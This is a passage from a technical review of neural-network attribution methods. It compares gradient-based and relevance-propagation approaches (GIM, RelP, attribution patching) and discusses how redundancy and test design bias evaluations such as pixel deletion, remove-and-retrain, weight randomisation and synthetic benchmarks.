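AttnLRP already treats the divisor as a constant and splits products in half, so GIM takes two of its three changes from relevance propagation. Only the softmax change is new, and Edin and colleagues chose it empirically rather than deriving it from the joint effect.

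They tested GIM on a benchmark for finding circuits, small sets of components and connections that account for a behaviour. The main score measures how much of the model's performance the selected circuits preserve. GIM averaged 2.13 over eleven combinations of model and task. The same procedure averaged 0.93 with ordinary gradients and 1.56 with Integrated Gradients. On a second score, which ignores the signs of the attributions, GIM did only about as well as the version with Integrated Gradients.

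For three of these combinations, Edin and colleagues report scores for real patching of single connections. These were 2.30, 1.21 and 0.85, while GIM scored 2.24, 2.02 and 2.47. GIM can score higher even though it is an approximation, because isolating a circuit removes many connections at once and single patches don't measure the combined effect.

It is less clear how much of GIM's success comes from handling redundant attention. In a related test, Edin and colleagues removed high-scoring words from the prompt and measured the drop in the prediction. For Gemma-2 2B on yes/no questions, full GIM scored 0.59. The score fell to 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the fixed divisor and 0.09 without the halving. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B on a fact-checking task, removing the softmax change raised the score from 0.51 to 0.62. Edin and colleagues did find redundant attention in every input they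 examined, with averages between 65 and 1,200 instances per input.

Edin and colleagues warn that GIM assumes a change always affects all the interacting attention scores together. When a change affects only one score, the ordinary gradient estimates its effect better.

### RelP and relevance coefficients

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation:

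ĉ(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ρ(n),

where ρ(n) is the relevance of a component divided by its activation. For linear layers they use the basic rule, which leaves the gradient unchanged. In GPT-2, the only differences from attribution patching are in the normalisation layers, where RelP treats the divisor as a constant, and in the activation functions of the MLPs. Models with gated MLPs also need the rule that splits products in half.

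Holding the divisor fixed can predict the effect of real patching well, even though patching can change the divisor, because patching often replaces an activation with one of similar length and a different direction. For example, replacing (3, 4) with (5, 0) leaves the length at 5 and raises the first normalised coordinate from 0.6 to 1. With a fixed divisor, the estimated change is 2/5 = 0.4, which is exact. The full gradient gives 0.64, because its linear approximation includes a change in length that does not occur.

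The MLPs in GPT-2 use GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU. For GELU, RelP replaces the derivative with the ratio of output to input, as basic relevance propagation does for tanh. At an input of −1, the derivative is −0.08 and the ratio is 0.16. If patching moves the input to 0, the output rises by 0.16, so the ratio gives the exact change and the derivative has the wrong sign. If patching moves the input to −2, the output rises by 0.11, so the ratio has the wrong sign. The better choice depends on the activations that patching inserts, so finding out which works in practice takes an experiment.

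Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of sentences from the task with Mary and John. The table shows the correlation between the estimated effects and those of real activation patching, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Running total after each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
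| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

RelP improves greatly on attribution patching for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models. For attention outputs, attribution patching was usually already good, and RelP was slightly worse in GPT-2 small. Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested, had correlations of at most 0.622 even with RelP, so the method may not be reliable in larger models. These results all come from one task with three sentence templates.

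Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version of RelP that treats the attention weights as constants. This version gives a component no credit for influencing where a head attends, which is a large part of what happens in the task with Mary and John.

RelP doesn't solve the problem of an inactive backup either. In the small model with ReLU(1 − a), the basic rule gives the name mover the same coefficient as the gradient does, so the predicted loss is still 1.2.

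### Predicting the effect of one head

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared GIM's estimates with the true effects, found by patching one component at a time. For each of 13 combinations of model and task, they measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of the 13. In GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, the error was 55% for GIM and 18% for attribution patching.

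This is consistent with the circuit benchmark because GIM estimates joint effects, so it should overstate the effect of removing one of two interchangeable components. A GIM score is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a single intervention.

Zhang and Wang improve the single-component estimate by adding a second-order term:

ĉ = ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ = n(x′) − n(x) and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the activation. This needs one more backward pass for each component. They found that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network (r = 0.04).

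Adding the second-order term lowered the error in GPT-2 from 18% to 12%. Dividing the patch into five steps and applying the correction at each step lowered it to 3%, about the same as Integrated Gradients along the path between the two activations. In Pythia-410M on the same task, applying the correction in a single step overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while using five steps lowered it to 18%.

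The small model with a backup shows why using several steps can matter. At a = 1.2 the second derivative is zero, so a single correction changes nothing. With five equal steps from 1.2 to 0, only the first starts above 1, where the derivative is 1. The other four start where the derivative is 0, so the predicted loss is 0.24, close to the true 0.2.

### Gradients that are too small or too large

Redundancy can hide a component from the gradient or make it look more important than it is:

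| Example | Loss predicted by the gradient | Loss without one component | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Name mover a = 1.2 with an inactive backup | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

If a and b are both 1, the output of min(1, a + b) is saturated, so its gradient with respect to each component is zero even though removing both would change the output. Gradients can also overstate the effect of removing a name mover head alone, because they don't account for a backup head that compensates only after a large change.

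Removing a head can leave accuracy unchanged even if no other head compensates for it. Suppose the right answer's logit is the sum of contributions of 1 from each of three heads, and the best wrong answer has a logit of 0.5. Removing one or two heads doesn't change the model's answer, but removing all three does. The derivative of the right answer's logit with respect to each head's contribution is 1, even though accuracy doesn't depend on any single head.

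In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) reports large gradients for attention heads that seemed dispensable. The experiments used four-layer transformers, each with 16 heads and four MLPs, trained to reverse or sort short lists of numbers and tested on longer lists. Ye ranked these components by gradient size and by how much accuracy fell when he replaced each one's output with its average. The mean correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across the ten models.

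Components with large gradients but little individual effect, which Ye calls Gradient Bloats, were most common in the second layer. Hidden Heroes, which have small gradients but large effects, were most common in the last layer. In the sorting models, removing one Bloat reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing a model's Bloats together reduced it by 43.8 points.

Ye's figure of 14 times more damage than the individual results predict compares the joint loss with the average loss for one component, not with the sum of the separate losses. At his main threshold there were about 3.5 such heads per sorting model. If the joint test removed all of them, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that. This is still good evidence of redundancy on average, though not in every model. In one, the loss was 9 points for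 a single Bloat and only 14 for all of them.

These components mattered a lot as a group, so their large gradients weren't simply wrong, but the gradients were a poor guide to the effect of removing a single component.

The study provides weaker evidence about attribution patching than its title suggests. Ye took the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's weights, which measures the loss's sensitivity to small changes in those weights, whereas attribution patching multiplies the gradient with respect to activations by an actual change in those activations. The gradients in the sorting models also shrank from 0.172 in the second layer to 0.052 in the last, so a component's position may partly explain the poor ranking, even without redundancy. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Ye leaves open whether the pattern also occurs in pretrained language models.

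*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small by measuring how much the effect of removing each head grows once other heads are gone. In the example, removing the backup has no effect while the name mover is present and an effect of 1 when it is absent, so the backup's score is 1. Ranking heads by this score identified the backups that Wang and colleagues had documented, with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. Removing the main heads while keeping the selected backups from responding sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. The method needs to know which main heads to remove first, so it can add missing backups to an explanation but can't find the main heads itself.

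## Tests that compare gradient maps with relevance maps

There is no ground truth for how much each pixel mattered to a trained classifier, so researchers compare attribution methods with indirect tests. They delete pixels, randomize the network's weights, use synthetic images in which the important pixels are known, or switch off hidden units. Redundant evidence and shared neurons distort each test differently, so a method can do well on one test and poorly on another.

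### Deleting and inserting pixels

A deletion test removes the highest-ranked parts of a picture first and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred picture and adds the parts in the same order.

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek and colleagues replaced 9 × 9 pixel squares with random colours, one after another, until they had replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture. They scored each ranking by the average drop in the output,

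AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)],

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after k replacements, k runs from 0 to L, and the result is averaged over all pictures.

LRP scored highest on all three datasets, with 5,040 pictures from each. Deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation, came second and gradient maps came last. On SUN397, a set of scene photographs, the gradient maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest this happened because the classifier was trained on a different dataset, so its derivatives on these pictures described a part of the function that training had not shaped properly.

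The result is weaker evidence for relevance propagation than it seems. The gradient maps contained only magnitudes, while the LRP maps kept the sign and included the activations. With the smaller of the two constants tested, ε = 0.01, the epsilon rule is nearly the same as gradient times input in a ReLU network. Part of LRP's lead may therefore come from keeping the sign. For example, f = 3a + 2b − 4c has an output of 1 when all inputs are 1. Deleting inputs in order of magnitude removes c first and raises the output to 5, whereas deleting them in order of signed value removes a first and lowers it to −2. Several members of the group had also helped develop LRP, although the test does not depend on conservation.

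Redundancy affects deletion and insertion in opposite ways. Let f = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1, and add a third input c that has no effect:

| Ranking | Average drop in deletion | Average output in insertion |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| a, c, b | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| c, a, b | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Deletion gives the same score to a ranking that misses the second copy and to one that starts with the useless input. Insertion gives the same score whether or not a ranking finds the second copy, because the first copy is enough. Together, the two scores distinguish all three rankings.

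On recent models, the highest insertion scores come from search methods, which are neither gradient nor relevance methods. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided pictures into 64 regions. The basic greedy search tries every remaining region and adds the one that raises the class probability most. Their version first looks for a good small set of regions, then continues greedily. On one set of ImageNet pictures, their version raised the insertion score of CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, from 0.843 to 0.868. Both searches scored much better than plain gradients.

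These searches optimise the quantity that the test measures, which accounts for part of their lead. In a ResNet-101, the greedy search needs about 4,000 runs of the model per picture, while a gradient needs one backward pass. The comparison did not include LRP.

In the two convolutional networks that they tested, the improved search raised insertion scores but made deletion scores worse (lower is better):

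| Network | Insertion, greedy → improved | Deletion, greedy → improved |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.841 → 0.848 | 0.130 → 0.142 |
| CLIP RN101 | 0.668 → 0.685 | 0.046 → 0.072 |

Redundant evidence would produce this pattern, since a search for regions that are sufficient on their own can succeed without finding every copy. But the pattern isn't universal. With two language models that answered questions about pictures, the improved search did slightly better on both scores in one of the two question sets. On that set, its insertion score for one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, was 0.935, compared with 0.765 and 0.775 for two methods that use backward passes.

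The best-known evidence for relevance maps in transformers comes from the 2024 paper that introduced AttnLRP. The paper reported that AttnLRP was more faithful than gradient-based methods in a vision transformer and several language models, including Llama 2.

### Retraining on what is left

A picture with grey or random patches looks unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because of the patches rather than the missing evidence. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar appearance.

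They therefore proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR). For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in every training and test image. They then trained five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset. The better the ranking, the lower the new networks' accuracy should be.

Gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking on ImageNet or on datasets of food and birds. SmoothGrad did even worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them over noisy copies of the input, and VarGrad takes their variance.

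The squared version of SmoothGrad averages g² and VarGrad takes the variance of g, so they differ only by the square of g's average. If a pixel's derivative is 2 in half of the noisy copies and −2 in the other half, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and both variants give it 4. A pixel with a constant derivative of 0.5 gets 0.5 from SmoothGrad, 0.25 from the squared version and 0 from VarGrad. So VarGrad marks the pixels whose gradient fluctuates across the noisy copies, which doesn't obviously correspond to evidence for the class.

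Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP, but *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran the test with gradient times input, which equals the basic LRP rule in ReLU networks. The main features of the object were still visible after the highest-ranked pixels were replaced, as they were with plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

Redundancy is a more serious problem when a new network is trained on the altered images than in simple deletion. Suppose a classifier recognises fire engines only by their ladders, and a correct map marks the ladder. With the ladders removed, the new network learns to use the colour and stays accurate, so the correct map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the redundant information is gone. They measure accuracy at several levels of removal, hoping to see a sudden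 drop at that point.

They checked their method on artificial data with 16 inputs,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

where the class depends on the sign of z, η is a disturbance shared by the inputs, and ε is noise. Only four entries of a are nonzero, so only four inputs carry information about the class. When they removed the other 12 first, the accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, but a retrained model lost nothing until they started to remove the informative four. They conclude that retraining correctly exposes the bad ranking, while the test without retraining is misleading.

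The formula suggests instead that the 12 inputs are suppressors. They contain the disturbance η, so the best linear model generally gives them weights to cancel it. On this interpretation, the original model got worse because it lost inputs it used, while a retrained model can cancel η with the remaining four.

For example, let x₁ = z + d, x₂ = z − d and x₃ = d. The model f = x₁ − x₃ recovers z, and without x₃ its output becomes z + d. A model retrained without x₃ can still recover z by computing (x₁ + x₂)/2. Remove-and-retrain would therefore rate x₃ as unimportant, which is true of the data but not of f. DiffROAR has the same limitation.

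Smooth maps also score better on the test. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly copies of each other, so a new network can still recognise a ladder after every second pixel of it is removed, but removing the same number of pixels in one solid patch erases whatever the patch covered. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent blurriness bias in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD.

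In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM's coarse maps scored slightly better on CIFAR-10 than the paper's own detailed maps, but smoothing the detailed maps removed the difference. In the same pixel-removal experiment, accuracy did not fall for Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were gone. Speckle is probably part of the reason gradient maps do badly on this test.

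*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map marks the ladder exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a ladder-shaped hole that can reveal the class.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, in one version layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. In a second test, they compared a normally trained network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

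*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that many methods produced nearly identical maps in both tests, and that these often resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Plain gradients did comparatively well, while guided backpropagation hardly changed when the upper layers were randomised. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation roughly copies the input. Positive-only relevance rules should also do badly, since their maps, once converged, barely depend on the layers above.

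Gupta and Arora explain that gradient times input can produce similar-looking maps from two unrelated random gradients, because both are multiplied by the same picture. For example, if half the pixels are 0, the others are 1, and the gradients are independent Gaussian noise, the magnitudes of the two gradients have a correlation of 0. Multiplying by the picture raises the correlation to 0.47, because both maps are then zero in the same places.

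Their competition between classes, described earlier, fixes this. In a randomised network, every class is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel, so the chosen class has the highest score at very few pixels and the map becomes nearly blank. They saw this in VGG-19 whichever single layer they randomised. The map does differ from the original, but this doesn't show that the original marked the right pixels.

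Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raise two objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. One is that uninformative noise easily passes these checks, because a method that produces new random numbers every time will give unrelated maps before and after randomisation. A gradient map that is mostly noise has some of the same advantage.

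Their other objection is that randomising from the top leaves the activations in the lower layers unchanged, so a strongly active channel will probably still contribute a lot to the output. Suppose two units have activations of 10 and 1, and both are given random Gaussian weights to the output. The first unit makes the larger contribution in 94% of cases, so a faithful relevance map should still highlight it most of the time. The gradient doesn't include the activations, so it ranks the first unit higher in only half of the cases. The test favours the gradient for this extra change, even though the relevance map is correct for the new network.

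In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the test in two ways. Their "smooth" version averages each map over noisy copies of the input before comparing, so that noise no longer counts as sensitivity to the weights. Their "efficient" version measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps pixel by pixel. This assumes that a network that has learned nothing should produce a less orderly map. They found both versions more reliable than the original. Both papers have co-authors who helped develop LRP, but the 94% in the example follows from the arithmetic alone.

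The revised randomisation tests still can't detect errors due to redundancy. The gradient of min(1, a + b) at (1, 1) is zero for both inputs. Random weights would usually produce a different map, so the gradient would pass the test although it missed both pieces of evidence. Entanglement also matters because lower-layer activations survive the randomisation, including those from concepts that never affected the output. The tests are useful for rejecting a method whose map doesn't change at all, but not for ranking the methods that remain.

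### Pictures with a known answer

Artificial data let researchers decide in advance which pixels a map should mark. Arras and colleagues used CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about computer-drawn scenes. A map is correct if its relevance lies on the object the question is about. Mass accuracy is the share of the relevance that lies inside the object's outline. Rank accuracy is the share of the n most relevant pixels that lie inside the outline, where n is the number of pixels the outline contains.

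LRP was among the best methods and outperformed plain gradients. But the z-plus maps for "sphere" and "cube" look the same, so a high score shows that a map highlights the object, not that it explains the answer.

Redundancy affects mass accuracy and rank accuracy differently. Suppose inputs a and b carry the same evidence, c is irrelevant, and a map gives them scores of 1, 0 and 0.1. Its mass accuracy is 1/1.1, or 0.91, although it misses b. Its rank accuracy is 0.5, because c ranks above b. Shared neurons lower both measures if a rule passes relevance to the wrong input. In the network with concepts A and B, the gradient and the basic relevance rule both have a mass accuracy of 1 for A, while the z-plus rule has 0.625.

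In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) use a different definition of correctness, under which a map should mark only the pixels that are statistically related to the class. Their images contain small block patterns on noisy backgrounds. One of their four tasks is linear. In the others, the class depends on patterns multiplied with the background, on patterns that move and rotate, or on an exclusive-or of two patterns. Many popular methods often did no better than edge detectors or random scores, and the explanations varied greatly between types of network, so the results show no clear advantage for either gradient or relevance maps.

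The definition matters most when background pixels are correlated. One background pixel can then act as a suppressor for a pixel in the pattern, and the benchmark counts any score on it as an error even if the network uses it. For the suppressor model f = x₁ − x₂, the correct answer would be x₁ alone, so half of the magnitude of the gradient (1, −1) would count as error.

The result can also depend on how the benchmark treats negative scores. At (6, 5), gradient times input gives (6, −5). Its mass accuracy is 1 if only positive relevance counts and 0.55 if magnitudes count. A relevance map may therefore score higher than a gradient map because of how the benchmark handles signs.

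### Switching off hidden units

Tests of hidden units usually set the most important channels to zero. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, compared several scores this way on 20 ImageNet classes. They collected the channel scores for many pictures of a class, grouped them into clusters and called the centre of each cluster a prototype. For a new picture, they removed channels in the order given by the nearest prototype of its class and measured the change in the logit. The table shows their results, averaged over layers (higher is better):

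| Channel score | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 12.2 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| LRP, mixed rules | 12.6 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 12.2 | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 12.0 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Maximum activation | 11.9 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Mean activation | 11.1 | 13.1 | 5.9 |

The epsilon rule and gradient times activation are tied in the first two networks, as expected, because those networks use ReLUs. EfficientNet uses a smooth nonlinear function and gates, so the two methods can differ there. LRP's lead of 0.7 is large compared with the standard errors of 0.03.

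LRP also did better in EfficientNet when Dreyer and colleagues used the scores to assign pictures to one of eight related animal classes. Scores from LRP's epsilon rule gave the right class for 71.3% of pictures, compared with 50.8% for gradient times activation and 36.1% for maximum activation. They think relevance separates the classes better because it filters out activations that don't matter for the prediction. The comparison with activations may be uneven, though, since a backward pass starts at a particular class's logit and can carry information about that class into the scores.

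These results do not settle whether shared neurons disturb gradients less, because all the gradient-based scores in the table include the activation. The removal order also comes from a prototype, so the test measures how well a typical ranking works rather than how well a method explains one prediction.

When features are entangled, removing a neuron can affect more than one concept. In the two-neuron network with A and B both present, switching off neuron 1 lowers the output by 1.6, which equals its relevance, but removing only concept A would lower it by 1. The test therefore favours scores that include the neuron's activation, even the part due to another concept.

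Kumar and Ahuja make a similar criticism of deletion tests for concepts in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026). Setting a concept to zero may leave part of it behind or alter other concepts. It can also produce activations that no real image would cause, and the network's response to these may have little to do with how it normally works.

Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), removes nothing. It tries to rebuild every logit from the explanation alone, as a sum of the concept readings multiplied by their importances:

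ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pₖ,

where pₖ is the reading for concept k and αᵢₖ is its importance for class i. SURF then measures the error in the logits and in the probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it is the amount of probability assigned to the wrong classes.

Kumar and Ahuja checked the SURF measure by starting with a perfect explanation, the weights of the last layer, for which the probability error was 0. The error rose to 0.862 when they randomised the importances and to 0.883 when they also randomised the concept directions. An earlier measure still gave a perfect score with random importances because it did not use them.

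A sparse autoencoder was the best of seven concept methods tested on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. It reproduced the network's top class for 99.2% of pictures but still assigned 19.5% of the probability to the wrong classes. The other six methods had errors from 38.4% to 93.2%. Each method could use only five concepts per class. Kumar and Ahuja did not test whether people could understand the concepts.

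SURF can't be used to choose between gradients and relevance because it applies only to the last layer, where the logits are weighted sums and the basic relevance rule equals gradient times activation. It also can't test how importance is divided between redundant concepts, because if two concepts always have the same reading, any division gives the same logits.

The comparable tests for language models are the patching experiments in the previous section, where RelP did well on single patches and GIM did well on joint effects.

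### Which method each test favours

| Test | Favoured method | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | LRP over gradient magnitudes in 2015 | Gives little credit for finding only one of several copies; altered pictures look unnatural |
| Inserting pixels | Search methods in 2026, with no LRP in the comparison | Gives no credit for finding further copies |
| Remove-and-retrain | SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad; LRP not tested | The new network uses the remaining copies; smooth maps do better |
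| Parameter randomisation | Plain gradients over guided backpropagation and positive-only relevance | Noise counts as sensitivity; activations survive the randomisation |
| CLEVR-XAI | LRP over plain gradients | Accepts maps that find the object but don't depend on the answer |
| XAI-TRIS | No consistent winner | Counts suppressors as errors even if the network uses them |
| Switching off hidden channels | LRP over gradient times activation in EfficientNet; a tie in ReLU networks under the epsilon rule | Removes every concept that shares the channel |
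| SURF | Doesn't separate gradient times activation from basic LRP | Covers only the last layer; can't detect how importance is split between copies |
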